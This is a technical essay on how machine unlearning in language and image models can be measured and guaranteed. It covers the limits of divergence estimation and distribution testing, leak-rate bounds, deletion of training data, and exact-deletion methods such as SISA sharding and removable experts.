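The term −E[ln q(x)] is the cross-entropy, which the developer can estimate by averaging −ln q(x) over held-out texts. The entropy of the retain distribution, H(p_r) = −E[ln p_r(x)], measures how unpredictable its texts are. It contains p_r(x), for which nobody has a formula.

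The entropy cancels when the developer compares two models on the same population. If one has a cross-entropy of 220 nats on 100-token texts and the other has 225, the first is closer to p_r by 5 nats. But their distances from p_r could be 0 and 5, or 100 and 105.

Collecting more text doesn't solve this. Suppose the true entropy is 200 nats, so that the first model is 20 nats from p_r. Let p′ be the uniform distribution over a list of 10^14 texts drawn from p_r. A million texts from p′ have a 99.5% chance of containing no repeats, so they look just like a million texts from p_r, and the model's cross-entropy is about 220 nats on both. But the entropy of p′ is ln(10^14), or about 32 nats, so the model is about 188 nats from p′. Nobody believes that language works like p′, but ruling it out requires an assumption about language in addition to the sample.

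The problem extends beyond text. *On the Estimation of Information Measures of Continuous Distributions* (2020) shows that samples alone are not, in general, enough to estimate a KL divergence accurately. An event too rare to appear in the sample can change the divergence by any amount, because the log-ratio in its formula is unbounded.

Knowing p_r would not solve the problem for the developer of a GAN either. *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (2018) considers the case where one distribution is known completely and the other only through N samples. No procedure that is valid for every pair of distributions can then guarantee that the KL divergence is larger than about ln N, which is 13.8 nats for a million samples. This is because the GAN might draw one output in N, on average, from p_r. A sample of N outputs has about a 37% chance of containing none of these,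 yet this small component alone keeps KL(p_r‖q) at or below ln N.

### The classifier's sample size does not carry over

Cross-entropy is also harder to estimate than an error rate. Hoeffding's inequality, which gave the figure of 18,445, needs a bounded loss, but −ln q(x) grows without limit as q(x) approaches zero. A different inequality could be used if the loss had well-behaved tails, but *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023) notes that it doesn't obviously have them. If the model gives a probability of almost zero to one lawful document in a million, a sample of 18,445 will probably miss that document, even though its loss could dominate the average.

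The remedy in that paper is prediction smoothing. The developer replaces each next-token distribution with a mixture,

(1 − α)·q(next token | text so far) + α/V,

where V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary and α is a small number. No token now has a probability below α/V, so the loss per token is at most ln(V/α). *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) uses the same mixture and gives the exact range of the loss, which is ln(1 + (1 − α)V/α) in nats. For V = 50,000 and α = 0.01, it is 15.4 nats.

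Hoeffding's inequality still applies, but over this wider range the developer needs about 4.4 million held-out documents to estimate the average loss per token to within 0.01 nats with 95% confidence. The documents must be independent, and the tokens within one document can't be counted as separate samples because they depend on each other.

This result also applies to the smoothed model. With α = 0.01, the smoothed model picks about one token in a hundred uniformly at random, so 63% of its 100-token texts contain at least one such pick, and nobody would deploy it. A smaller α produces fewer random tokens but widens the range of the loss, and *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025) derives a value of α that balances these two effects. The smoothed loss is still a poor guide to extreme failures, because it is nearly the same whether the original model gives a token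 one chance in a billion or one chance in 10^30.

### Rare leaks barely change the average

Suppose the developer somehow learns KL(p_r‖q) exactly. It may still reveal very little about whether the model has forgotten anything. Let the unlearned model follow p_r most of the time and produce an item from p_f with probability η:

q = (1 − η)·p_r + η·p_f.

Since η·p_f(x) can't be negative, q(x) is at least (1 − η)·p_r(x) for every x. The ratio p_r(x)/q(x) is therefore at most 1/(1 − η), and so

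KL(p_r‖q) ≤ −ln(1 − η).

When η is small, the right-hand side is almost exactly η.

| Share of outputs from p_f (η) | Largest possible KL(p_r‖q), in nats | Expected items from p_f in a million outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 100 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 10,000 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 500,000 |
| 0.99 | 4.61 | 990,000 |

If a model outputs items it should have forgotten at a rate of η = 0.0001, a million outputs will contain about 100 of them, but the divergence is at most about 0.0001 nats. By Hoeffding's inequality, estimating the average loss to within 0.0001 nats with 95% confidence requires 184 million held-out texts, even if the loss ranges over only one nat.

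The last row of the table applies an old observation about image models to unlearning. Theis and colleagues mixed a good model with white noise, so that 99% of the samples were noise, and showed that the log-likelihood falls by at most ln 100, or 4.61 nats. Even on images of 32 by 32 pixels, the log-likelihoods of different models can differ by thousands of nats. If p_f replaces the noise, the model produces forgotten images 99% of the time and still has a higher log-likelihood on held-out retain images than most of its competitors.

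Held-out retain data miss the leaks because they contain only what the model should produce. The divergence in the other direction, KL(q‖p_r), does count the leaks, and it was infinite for the phone number that the retrained model never printed. But suppose η = 0.0001 and p_f consists of a single text to which p_r gives a probability of e^−200, which is plausible for an ordinary 100-token text. The divergence is then only about 0.019 nats. The developer could not tell from any sample whether p_r gives the text a probability of e^−200 or zero, and the model leaks equally often in both cases.

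Block, Mohri and colleagues (2026) therefore add a second error in *Temper-Then-Tilt*, the average gap between p_r and q over the forget distribution. They concede that both errors are intractable to compute for language models. *How Faithful is your Synthetic Data?* (2021) responds to the noise example by scoring individual samples instead of the whole distribution. For unlearning, this means checking each output for leaks.

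### Testing whether two distributions are equal

The developer might be able to test whether q equals p_r without measuring a distance between them. *Topics and Techniques in Distribution Testing* (Canonne, 2023) surveys results on how many samples such tests need. The basic problem is uniformity testing, which means deciding from samples whether an unknown distribution over k possible outcomes is uniform or at least ε away from uniform in total variation distance. This requires on the order of √k/ε² samples.

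One test that achieves this rate counts how many pairs of samples match. Two draws from a uniform distribution over k outcomes match with probability 1/k. If the distribution is more than ε away from uniform, they match with probability greater than (1 + 4ε²)/k. With k = 1,000,000 and ε = 0.1, √k/ε² is 100,000 samples, which form about five billion pairs. On average, about 5,000 of these pairs match if the distribution is uniform, and at least 5,200 match if it is more than ε away. The standard deviation of the count under uniformity is about 70, so a difference of 200 is detectable. Learning the whole distribution to the same accuracy would take on the order of 100 million samples.

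The developer's problem is harder than uniformity testing in two ways. First, the developer has only samples from p_r, just as with a GAN's output distribution. Testing whether two unknown distributions are equal takes on the order of k^(2/3)/ε^(4/3) + √k/ε² samples, or about 315,000 in the same example. Second, this test is only guaranteed to accept distributions that are exactly equal, and no real model matches p_r exactly. A test that must accept small differences and reject large ones typically needs far more samples.

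For text with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a length of 100, k is about 10^470, and its square root is 10^235. Any sample that people could collect from a uniform distribution of this size would contain no coincidences to count. A small colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values between 0 and 255, which makes about 10^7398 possible images. Canonne notes that testing in total variation distance becomes impossible if a developer treats the values as continuous and assumes nothing else about the density.

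### Cheaper tests and what they require

These figures are worst cases over every distribution on those sequences, including ones that look nothing like language. At least three approaches can reduce the number of samples needed, but each requires something extra.

Language uses only a tiny part of the space of possible sequences, but that part can still be very large. If only two tokens were plausible at each position, there would still be 2^100 sequences of length 100, and the square root of that is about 10^15. Stronger structure can make testing easier. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) tests a language model against a reference distribution generated by a weighted automaton, a machine with finitely many states and a weight on each transition. The automaton's structure lets the tester reduce an infinite set of strings to a finite one and then use a standard test. But the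 tester must know the reference distribution completely, and nobody has a complete description of p_r for a web corpus.

A developer can compare a test statistic based on selected features of the texts instead of comparing whole distributions. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) did this in *Model Equality Testing* to check whether companies that sell access to Meta's Llama models were running the models Meta had released. They took pairs of answers to the same prompt and counted the positions where their tokens matched. If a company's model and Meta's have the same output distribution, an answer from one and an answer from the other should match at as many positions, on average, as two answers from the same model.

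The test detected a compressed or watermarked model with a median probability of 77.4% at a false-alarm rate of 5%, using 25 prompts, an average of ten samples per prompt and answers of up to 50 tokens. A version that compares characters, used because many services don't return tokens, flagged 11 of 31 commercial services at less than a dollar per audit. So 250 samples can be enough to find differences in a space of 10^235 possible answers, if the differences affect the chosen feature.

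Extra samples won't help if the statistic can't detect the difference between two models. Suppose one model prints "Alice Paris" half the time and "Bob Rome" the other half, while a second prints "Alice Rome" and "Bob Paris" equally often. Treat each word as one token. Every word is equally common at each position in both models, so Gao and colleagues' statistic has an expected value of zero. Yet the two models never produce the same text, and they reveal different facts about Alice. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their distance can be zero for unequal distributions. In their experiments, the test was much weaker at detecting a switch from 32-bit to 16-bit arithmetic.

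This approach can also miss rare leaks. If a model leaks in one output out of 10,000, a sample of 250 outputs has only a 2.5% chance of containing a leak. And when the test does find a difference, the difference may be unrelated to the forget set. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model on computer code, and their test detected a change in how the model continued Wikipedia paragraphs. If an unlearning method slightly changed a model's general writing style, the model could fail an equality test without leaking anything.

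The largest reductions in the number of queries come from having access to a model's conditional probabilities as well as complete samples. *Random Restrictions of High-Dimensional Distributions and Uniformity Testing with Subcube Conditioning* (Canonne, Chen and colleagues, 2019) studies strings of n binary values. Its uniformity tester, which can fix some of the values and draw the others at random, needs on the order of √n/ε² queries, ignoring logarithmic factors. With ordinary samples, the number is on the order of 2^(n/2)/ε². For n = 100, √n is 10 and 2^(n/2) is about 10^15.

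Language models allow a similar kind of query, because a user can supply the start of a text and ask for the next token. Price and colleagues used this to estimate the total variation distance between two models, π and μ. Their method starts from an identity,

TV(π, μ) = E_{x∼π}[ max(0, 1 − μ(x)/π(x)) ].

The developer draws a text from π, computes its probability under both models, and records the number in the brackets. This number lies between 0 and 1, so Hoeffding's inequality applies without any smoothing. For a margin of 0.01 and 95% confidence, the developer needs 18,445 texts, the same as for the classifier, and this requirement no longer depends on the number of possible sequences. Each text takes n queries to generate and 2n to score, so texts of 100 tokens require about 5.5 million queries.

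If the models return tokens but no probabilities, Price and colleagues' method needs on the order of n²K/ε² queries, where K is the largest number of tokens that can come next at any point. For K = 20, that is about two billion queries, ignoring constants and logarithms. If the servers are unstable, the measured distance between a model and itself can even be above zero until the developer averages over repeated queries. But the method still works in cases where KL divergence fails, such as when one server samples from only the 20 most likely tokens and another from the top 30.

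This method requires the developer to compute the probability of a text under both distributions. The developer can compute q(x) for any text, but can't compute p_r(x) from a corpus. The method can measure how far an unlearned language model is from a retrained one, if the developer can retrain one, but the distance from the retrained model to p_r remains unknown for the reasons given above. An estimate with a margin of 0.01 could also miss a leak rate of 0.0001, which is a hundred times smaller.

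### No leaks in 3,000 samples

Counting leaks directly is much simpler than comparing distributions. The developer fixes a distribution of prompts, draws N of them independently, generates one answer to each, and has someone check whether the answer contains forgotten material. If the true leak rate is r, the probability of seeing no leaks is (1 − r)^N. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for r gives

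r = 1 − 0.05^(1/N) ≈ 3/N,

because ln 20 is almost exactly 3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If 3,000 answers contain no leaks, the developer can say with 95% confidence that the leak rate is at most about 0.1%. Neither p_r nor the model's probabilities are needed, so this works for a GAN as well as for a language model.

A rate of 0.1% allows 1,000 leaks in a million answers. A model that leaks once in 10,000 answers has a 74% chance of passing a test with 3,000 samples, and bounding the rate at that level takes about 30,000 clean answers. If the checker detects only half of all leaks, perhaps because it misses paraphrases, the bound doubles from 0.1% to 0.2%. The answers must also be independent random draws. If the model always selects the most likely next token, asking the same prompt 3,000 times normally gives the same answer each time, which counts as one observation.

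The rule bounds the average leak rate over the chosen prompt distribution, and the rate for a particular prompt can be far higher. Suppose one prompt in 2,000 always makes the model reveal the year the bridge opened, and no other prompt does. The average leak rate is 0.05%, although the rate for each of the bad prompts is 100%. The model has a 22% chance of answering 3,000 sampled prompts without revealing the year.

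A fixed list of test prompts gives even less assurance. There are about 10^94 possible prompts of 20 tokens, so a list of a million covers practically none of them. For any such list, two models could give identical answers to every prompt on it even though one of them leaks on all other prompts, and the test could not tell them apart. Random prompts partly avoid this problem, because they would probably expose a model that leaks on a large share of the distribution. They help only if the developer draws them after unlearning is finished, since otherwise the model could learn to refuse them.

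The developer must also guess what users will ask. If no prompt is more than c times as likely among real users as in the test, then the leak rate among users is at most c times the leak rate in the test. A 0.1% bound on the test leak rate therefore gives a 1% bound for users if c is 10, but if c is 1,000 it gives a 100% bound, which every model satisfies. c could be much larger than 1,000, because someone who wants to know when the bridge opened will ask about little else, while a test based on ordinary traffic might include that question once in a million prompts.

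## Editing the training data until its distribution has changed enough

All of these checks apply to a finished model. A developer willing to retrain can instead state the guarantee about the training data. They delete documents until the remaining data are statistically far from the unwanted population and close to the wanted one, then train a new model on what is left.

*Distributional Unlearning* (Allouah, Guerraoui and Koyejo, 2025) formally defines this idea and studies which examples a developer should delete, and how many. It appeared at ICLR 2026 as *Distributional Machine Unlearning via Selective Data Removal*. All three researchers had also worked on the deletion-capacity results for convex losses, which give a different kind of guarantee.

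### Far from one population, close to another

Write p_e for the edited distribution, which the remaining data represent. It satisfies (α,ε)-distributional unlearning if

KL(p_f‖p_e) ≥ α (removal) and KL(p_r‖p_e) ≤ ε (preservation).

The paper writes p_1, p_2 and p for p_f, p_r and p_e. Here α and ε are divergences in nats, and this ε is unrelated to the one in (ε,δ)-unlearning.

Both inequalities can be restated as bounds on cross-entropy, the average log-loss. If a language model learns p_e exactly, its cross-entropy exceeds the lowest possible value by at least α nats on texts from p_f and by at most ε nats on texts from p_r.

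Allouah and colleagues prove the result for classifiers, with a correction for any divergence that lies in the inputs alone. Let I_f be that divergence for the unwanted population p_f, and I_r for the wanted population p_r. The best predictor for the edited data has an excess loss of at least α − I_f on p_f and at most ε − I_r on p_r.

The correction can cancel the removal guarantee. If unwanted comments use different words from wanted ones, but people label both by the same rule, all the divergence is in the inputs, so α − I_f is zero or negative. A classifier that learns the rule from wanted comments alone may label the unwanted ones perfectly.

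### The frontier for two Gaussians

A Gaussian example shows the trade-off between removal and preservation. The unwanted, wanted and edited data all have variance 1, and their means are 0, 2 and m respectively. The KL divergence between two such Gaussians is half the squared distance between their means, so α can be at most m²/2 and ε must be at least (2 − m)²/2.

| Edited mean m | Removal α | Preservation ε |
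|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1.5 | 1.125 | 0.125 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 2.5 | 3.125 | 0.125 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 0.5 |

With equal amounts of wanted and unwanted data, m starts at 1. Moving it to 2 improves both columns. Beyond 2, removal keeps improving but preservation gets worse. The best available pairs form a frontier, which Allouah and colleagues give for Gaussians that share a covariance:

ε = (√α − √KL(p_f‖p_r))², for α ≥ KL(p_f‖p_r).

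Here KL(p_f‖p_r) is 2. For α = 3.125, the formula gives (1.768 − 1.414)² = 0.125, which agrees with the table. Setting m = 1.5 also gives 0.125 but removes much less, so that point is not on the frontier.

A Gaussian fitted only to wanted data has m = 2, so at m = 2.5 the edited distribution is further from the unwanted data than a model trained without any of it. This is an error by the retraining standard, although a developer who wants suppression might welcome it. To reach m = 2.5, the developer would have to delete all the unwanted samples and about 30% of the wanted ones, starting with the lowest values.

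### Which samples to delete

Allouah and colleagues compare two rules for choosing which unwanted samples to delete. Random removal chooses them at random. Selective removal chooses those furthest from the mean of the wanted samples. In both cases, the developer then fits a Gaussian to all the remaining samples.

Random removal only reduces the number of unwanted samples, while selective removal also ensures that those left are the ones most like the wanted data. When the two populations overlap heavily, the shift in the fitted mean scales with the square of the share of unwanted samples kept under selective removal, but only with the share itself under random removal. Under the simplified formulas, a developer can reach ε = 0.01 while keeping about 32% of the unwanted samples with selective removal, but only 10% with random removal. These formulas ignore constants, including one that depends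 on how far apart the populations are.

The full theorems are cautious. For random removal, the guaranteed α is

(1/2 − 3r²) · KL(p_f‖p_r),

minus a sampling error, where r is the number of remaining unwanted samples divided by the number of wanted ones. If the two groups start out equal in size, this guarantees nothing until the developer has deleted 59% of the unwanted samples. Even after complete deletion it promises only half of KL(p_f‖p_r), when the true value is close to all of it.

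The experiments measured how many unwanted samples each rule had to delete to reach a target. For the Gaussians, the target was half the divergence that deleting everything would give. For the real datasets, it was half the original recall or accuracy on unwanted data.

| Data | Measure on unwanted data | Random: share deleted | Selective: share deleted | Fewer deletions than random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
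| Gaussians, means 0.5 apart | KL divergence | 65% | 18% | 72% |
| Gaussians, means 5 apart | KL divergence | 65% | 50% | 23% |
| Jigsaw toxic comments | Recall | 100% | 85% | 15% |
| SMS spam | Recall | 90% | 75% | 17% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | Accuracy on cats | 80% | 50% | 38% |

The selective column uses whichever scoring rule worked best on each dataset, so a developer who had to choose a rule in advance might save less. In a revised version of the paper, selective removal saves 15% to 82% compared with deleting everything.

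On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the unwanted population was the cats. Deleting cat pictures changed accuracy on the other nine classes by less than three percentage points. Deleting half of the cat pictures halved the accuracy on cats, but the classifier still recognised many of them.

Unlearning was harder on the Jigsaw comments, where the unwanted population was the 8.6% of comments that contained certain swear words and the model's task was to recognise toxic comments. Profane comments also help a model recognise toxicity in clean language, so deleting all of them sharply reduced performance on the retained comments. Deleting up to 60% made almost no difference to that performance, but recall on profane comments only fell markedly at around 80% deletion. The Gaussian model doesn't capture this conflict, because in that model complete deletion does no harm to the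 wanted population.

### Replacing KL divergence with a hypothesis test

A KL divergence can be large because of a few items. Suppose p_f is uniform over 50 unwanted documents and a developer deletes one of them. The other 49 make up a tenth of the edited corpus, and the rest follows p_r. If p_r never produces the deleted document, KL(p_f‖p_e) is infinite, so the removal condition holds for every α. KL(p_r‖p_e), which measures preservation, is at most 0.105 nats. The edit therefore scores very well even though 49 of the 50 unwanted documents remain.

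*Statistical Unlearning of Distributions* (Pandey and Kulkarni, 2026) replaces the divergence with the error rates of a hypothesis test. An examiner receives one item and must decide which of two distributions, P or Q, it came from. A false alarm is an item from P that the examiner attributes to Q, and a miss is the reverse. The trade-off function T(P, Q) gives the lowest possible miss rate for each allowed false-alarm rate.

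The edited distribution must then satisfy two conditions at every false-alarm rate:

T(p_e, p_f) ≤ f_d (removal) and T(p_e, p_r) ≥ f_c (preservation).

The developer chooses the baselines f_d and f_c. A natural choice is to define each with a pair of unit-variance Gaussians, whose means are α apart for f_d and ε apart for f_c, so that α and ε are both measured in standard deviations.

In the Gaussian example, m = 2.5 gives α = 2.5 and ε = 0.5. An examiner who allows 5% false alarms then misses 19.6% of unwanted items when telling them from edited ones. Telling wanted items from edited ones is much harder, and the examiner misses 87.4%, compared with 95% for pure guessing. In the corpus with 49 remaining documents, the best examiner misses 49% of unwanted items at the same false-alarm rate, so that corpus fails the removal condition at α = 2.5 even though its KL divergence is infinite.

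On this scale the frontier is a straight line, α = Δ + ε, where Δ is the distance between the unwanted and wanted means in standard deviations. With Δ = 2 and ε = 0.5, α is 2.5. Squaring α and ε and halving the results gives 3.125 and 0.125 nats again, so both papers describe the same curve for Gaussians.

Pandey and Kulkarni prove that their conditions imply the KL version and a version for any other measure of distance that processing the data cannot increase, such as total variation distance. At m = 2.5, the total variation distance between p_e and p_r is at most 0.20, so the average of any score between 0 and 1 differs by at most 0.20 between wanted and edited data. The distance between p_e and p_f is at least 0.79. This bound is less useful because it only ensures that the average of some score differs by that much between edited and unwanted data, and a developer may care about a different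 score.

They also work out which edited distributions are possible for several other families. The Poisson family, which describes counts, comes closest to text. Suppose unwanted texts use a certain word five times on average and wanted texts use it twice. The developer requires edited texts to be at least as easy to tell apart from unwanted texts as Poisson counts with means 1 and 2, and at least as hard to tell apart from wanted texts as counts with means 1 and 0.8. The word's average count in the edited texts must then lie between 2 and 2.2. However, two corpora can use one word equally often and differ in everything else.

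### What deletion achieves with finite samples

The frontier describes theoretical distributions. Pandey and Kulkarni also examined what the two deletion rules can guarantee from finite samples and found that both fall short.

If we take 1,000 samples from each population in the Gaussian example and delete half of the unwanted ones at random, the edited mean should be about 1.33. The theorem guarantees, with 95% confidence, an α of 1.22 and an ε of 0.78, both in standard deviations. For the same ε, the frontier allows an α of 2.78. In general, the α that either rule guarantees is at most Δ − ε, while the frontier allows Δ + ε.

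Pandey and Kulkarni call this an information-computation gap. The term usually refers to problems that can be solved in principle but not by any known efficient method, and they don't show that here. Their result covers two particular rules and leaves open whether another fast procedure could do better. Much of the gap arises simply because both rules delete only unwanted samples and average the rest, so any unwanted samples they miss pull the mean back below 2. Estimating both means and setting m to 2.5 by hand would take hardly any computation, but it would edit the model, not the dataset.

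The two papers also seem to disagree about when selective removal is worthwhile. Allouah and colleagues expect the largest advantage when the populations are close together, and their Gaussian experiment agrees. In one dimension, Pandey and Kulkarni find that selective removal has the better guarantee only if the populations are far enough apart and the developer deletes at least about half of the unwanted samples. When the populations are almost identical, random removal has the better guarantee. These guarantees may be loose, so comparing them doesn't contradict the experiment, but it does show that the constant missing from the simplified formulas matters.

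### How far this reaches for generative models

Neither paper tested a generative model of text or images. Allouah and colleagues experimented with classifiers and fitted Gaussians, and Pandey and Kulkarni's results are theoretical. The definition applies to any distribution, but it gives odd numbers for a large corpus.

When unwanted texts make up a share η of the edited corpus and don't overlap with the rest, KL(p_f‖p_e) is ln(1/η). In the bridge example, 50 documents in a million give the opening year, so the untouched corpus already has an α of 9.9 nats. If the developer deletes 40 of them and the remaining ten still represent the same population, α rises only to 11.5, and a model may be able to learn the year from those ten. A developer could therefore meet a requirement of 9 nats without deleting anything. Reporting how much the edit increased α would be more informative.

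Total variation distance has the same problem, because the untouched corpus is already at distance 0.99995 from p_f. The full trade-off condition with a Gaussian baseline does reject the untouched corpus, but at α = 2.5 the violation appears only at false-alarm rates below about one in three million, so an ordinary sample is far too small to detect it.

Keeping some unwanted items is also riskier in a generative model, which can memorise a document and reproduce it. If a newspaper asks for the deletion of ten articles and the developer deletes only the eight most distinctive, the request hasn't been met, because two articles are still in the training data, though their statistical influence may be small. Pandey and Kulkarni say that they claim no formal privacy or deletion guarantee for the model.

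Both papers start from samples already labelled as wanted or unwanted. The labels for the Jigsaw comments came from a list of swear words. For a web corpus, the developer has to decide what p_f covers and then find enough examples of it, and neither paper offers a method for this.

The divergences are hard to measure even with labelled samples. Allouah and colleagues didn't calculate α or ε for the comments or photographs. They ranked items by the distance between simplified representations (embeddings), using weighted word counts for text and a neural network's internal features for images, and then measured the effect on recall and accuracy. A developer could estimate α and ε by assuming that the embedded data follow a simple distribution.

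An embedding discards information, which can never increase a KL divergence. So if the embedded versions of p_f and p_e are at least α apart, the distributions of the original texts must be too, which is enough to verify removal. Preservation is a serious problem for embeddings and for any other test on selected features, because a small measured ε doesn't show that the wanted data survived the edit.

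The same guarantee also takes more samples when the data has more dimensions. With 1,000 wanted samples in one dimension, and every unwanted sample deleted, Pandey and Kulkarni's bound guarantees an ε of about 0.10 standard deviations at 95% confidence. In a 768-dimensional embedding, the same number of samples guarantees only 0.93, and reaching 0.10 takes about 87,000. A developer with a web corpus could collect that many, but the bound also assumes that both populations are Gaussian with the same known spread in every direction, which may be far from true of real embeddings.

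The developer must still train the new model. For a large model trained from scratch, deleting 40 documents instead of 50 saves almost no computation, because the model must still be trained on the other million. Smaller forget sets mainly help with faster update methods, which need more computation as the number of deletions grows. Allouah and colleagues tested one such method, SalUn, which adjusts selected weights, on CIFAR-10. To reduce accuracy on cats to 20%, SalUn had to process 55% of the cat pictures under selective removal and 68% under random removal. The guarantee on the edited data doesn't cover such an update, because it assumes a model trained on those data. The developer would need separate evidence that the updated model is close to one retrained on them.

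## Deletion procedures designed to match retraining

A developer who updates a trained model can also prove a guarantee about the update procedure itself, usually (ε,δ)-unlearning. This guarantee requires the distributions over unlearned and retrained models to be nearly indistinguishable.

The inequality must hold for every training set and every forget set, so proving it doesn't require knowing p_r or p_f. It compares two programs that the developer runs, and the probabilities come from the random numbers those programs draw, such as Gaussian noise with a variance the developer chose.

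The guarantee still limits what the model produces, and it holds even if nobody measures the retrained model's output probabilities. Suppose a model retrained without the newspaper's ten articles would print a certain sentence from them with probability 0.001. At ε = 1, a model that has gone through the deletion procedure prints it with probability at most e × 0.001 + δ, or about 0.0027 + δ.

### What retraining costs

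A deletion procedure is useful only if it takes less computation than retraining. Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025), in *FlexOlmo*, trained a language model with 7 billion parameters on a trillion tokens, which took 512 H100 processors three days, or about 37,000 processor-hours. If one deletion request arrived every day and the developer retrained separately for each, the work would keep three clusters of that size constantly busy.

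A developer can save time by restarting from a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model from partway through training. In *Unlearning at Scale*, Abdullah X (2025) built a system that does this exactly. During training, the developer logs the order of the examples, the random seeds and the learning rates. To handle a deletion request, the developer goes back to the last checkpoint before any deleted example was used and reruns training from there, replacing each deleted example with a blank of zero weight.

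The result matched bit for bit a separate run with the same deletions, in models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, so the deletion itself causes no loss of quality. But the logged training only continued from a public checkpoint, so anything the model had learned before the logged training stays in it.

The method is also slow when the deleted examples are scattered. For m deleted examples at random positions in a single pass over T examples, the expected share of training to rerun is

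m(T + 1) / (T(m + 1)) ≈ m/(m + 1).

Deleting one example means rerunning half of the original run, and deleting 20 means rerunning 95% of it. In the test on the largest model, with 1,013 deletions, the rerun took 3,136 seconds, compared with 3,183 for the original run.

Abdullah X also tried two other ways of rerunning training on a smaller model. One dropped the deleted examples from their batches, and the other repacked the remaining examples into new batches. Both produced different weights from the logged rerun, although all three used the same retain set. All three are valid ways to retrain, so anyone claiming exact deletion has to specify which run the result matches.

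### Training on separate shards

Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, introduced the best-known method for making exact deletion cheaper, SISA training (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated). It works as follows:

1. The developer splits the training data into S shards and trains a separate model on each.
2. Within a shard, the data enter training one slice at a time, and the developer saves a checkpoint before each new slice.
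3. To answer a query, the system combines the S models' predictions, for instance by majority vote.
4. To delete an example, the developer finds its shard, returns to the checkpoint before its slice, and retrains that one model from there without the example.

The other S − 1 models never used the example, so the deletion is exact for any dataset. The reference is a set of shard models retrained on the retain set, not one large model trained on all of it. Deletion therefore does not reduce performance relative to that reference, but the system may be weaker than a single large model even before any deletion, because each shard model is trained on only 1/S of the data.

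With S equal shards, one deletion takes at most 1/S as much computation as full training. If k requests arrive together and fall on shards at random, the expected share of shards to retrain is 1 − (1 − 1/S)^k. The table gives this share for 20 shards, along with the speed-ups that Bourtoule and colleagues report for 20 shards of 50 slices each.

| Requests | Expected share of shards retrained | Speed-up from sharding alone | Reported speed-up with slicing |
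|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 20 | |
| 8 | 34% | 3.0 | 4.63 (Purchase, shopping records) |
| 18 | 60% | 1.7 | 2.45 (SVHN, photographs of house numbers) |
| 39 | 86% | 1.2 | 1.36 (ImageNet, photographs) |
| 60 | 95% | 1.05 | |

Bourtoule and colleagues found that sharding stops helping at about three requests per shard (the last row of the table). Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points on the shopping records and house numbers, but by 19.45 points on ImageNet, a much harder task. Starting each shard's model from a pretrained one reduced the drop in accuracy on complex tasks to about two points, but the guarantee then doesn't cover the pretraining data.

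The number of models that need retraining depends on how the developer assigns documents to shards. If the newspaper's ten articles are spread over 20 shards at random, about eight of the 20 models need retraining, but if each publisher's documents are kept in one shard, only one does. Bourtoule and colleagues tested a version that uses a forecast of who will ask for deletion. A bad forecast makes deletion slower but leaves it exact, so a mistaken assumption about the distribution of requests does relatively little harm.

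Text generators can't take a majority vote over labels, but they can average their next-token probabilities, which requires running several models for every token. Al Mahmud, Jebreel and colleagues (2025), in *DP2Unlearning*, consider SISA impractical for large language models because of the resources needed to store, retrain and run so many of them. *SoK* (2026), a review of unlearning methods, points out that using fewer shards reduces storage and training but makes each deletion require more computation.

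### Modules that a developer can remove

Several later methods keep one frozen base model and separate only the parts trained on data that someone may want deleted. These parts can be adapters, which are small sets of extra weights. Abdullah X describes S3T, which isolates data in a sequence of such components, and LMEraser, which gives each portion of the private data its own tuned prompt. A deletion then requires retraining only a small component. The guarantee doesn't cover the data used to train the base model.

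Shi and colleagues' FlexOlmo model family uses much larger modules. Each model is a mixture of experts, in which a router sends each token to a few of several sub-networks, called experts. The developer first trains a public model with 7 billion parameters. Each data owner then freezes a copy, trains one new expert beside it on 50 billion tokens of the owner's data, and contributes the expert and a vector that the router uses to select tokens for it. The full model has eight experts and 37 billion parameters, of which 20 billion are active for any token.

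To delete an owner's dataset, the developer removes the expert trained on it and that expert's router vector. This requires no training and no storage beyond the model itself. When Shi and colleagues removed the expert trained on news, the model got worse at writing news and stayed about the same on unrelated tasks.

They claim that removing an expert completely removes its data. This holds for the basic version, but they offer an optional step that tunes all the router vectors together on public texts resembling the owners' data. A classifier trained on each owner's data picks those texts, so one owner's data can slightly affect the others' vectors, and removing a single expert doesn't undo that. Without this step, the eight-expert model's average score falls from 52.4 to 51.3, which seems a small loss for exact deletion.

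The larger loss in quality comes from training the experts separately. In a smaller comparison on four datasets and 24 tasks, FlexOlmo averaged 47.8 and the public model alone averaged 36.9. An ordinary mixture of experts, trained jointly on all the data, scored 51.5 but used twice as much computation as FlexOlmo. With the same computation as FlexOlmo and half the data, it scored 46.3.

Removing an expert deletes the whole dataset it was trained on. If the newspaper had trained its own expert, it could withdraw all its articles at once. But if its ten articles were part of an expert trained on many newspapers, the developer would have to retrain that expert or lose the other newspapers' articles too. If the ten articles were in the public data, the developer would have to retrain the public model and every expert built on it.

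Removing an expert also doesn't guarantee that the model will never reproduce the texts that expert was trained on. Shi and colleagues gave models the first 32 tokens of each of 10,000 mathematical documents and counted how many they completed almost word for word. FlexOlmo with the mathematics expert completed 0.7%. The public model, which wasn't trained on any of the mathematical data, still completed 0.1%, apparently because some openings largely determine what follows.

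### Differentially private training

Differential privacy limits the influence of every record during training, before anyone knows which records will need to be deleted. In DP-SGD, the standard method for neural networks, the developer computes the gradient for each example, shortens it if it exceeds a fixed length, and adds Gaussian noise to the sum of the gradients before updating the weights. Each example can then change the model only slightly, and the noise hides most of that change.

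If a model is trained with pure differential privacy (δ = 0) at ε = 0.1 per record, deleting one record requires no computation because the model already satisfies the unlearning inequality at ε = 0.1. Bourtoule and colleagues object that each record still makes a small contribution, which forgetting should reduce to zero. The objection is fair if the developer has promised exact deletion, but (ε,δ)-unlearning explicitly allows a small contribution to remain.

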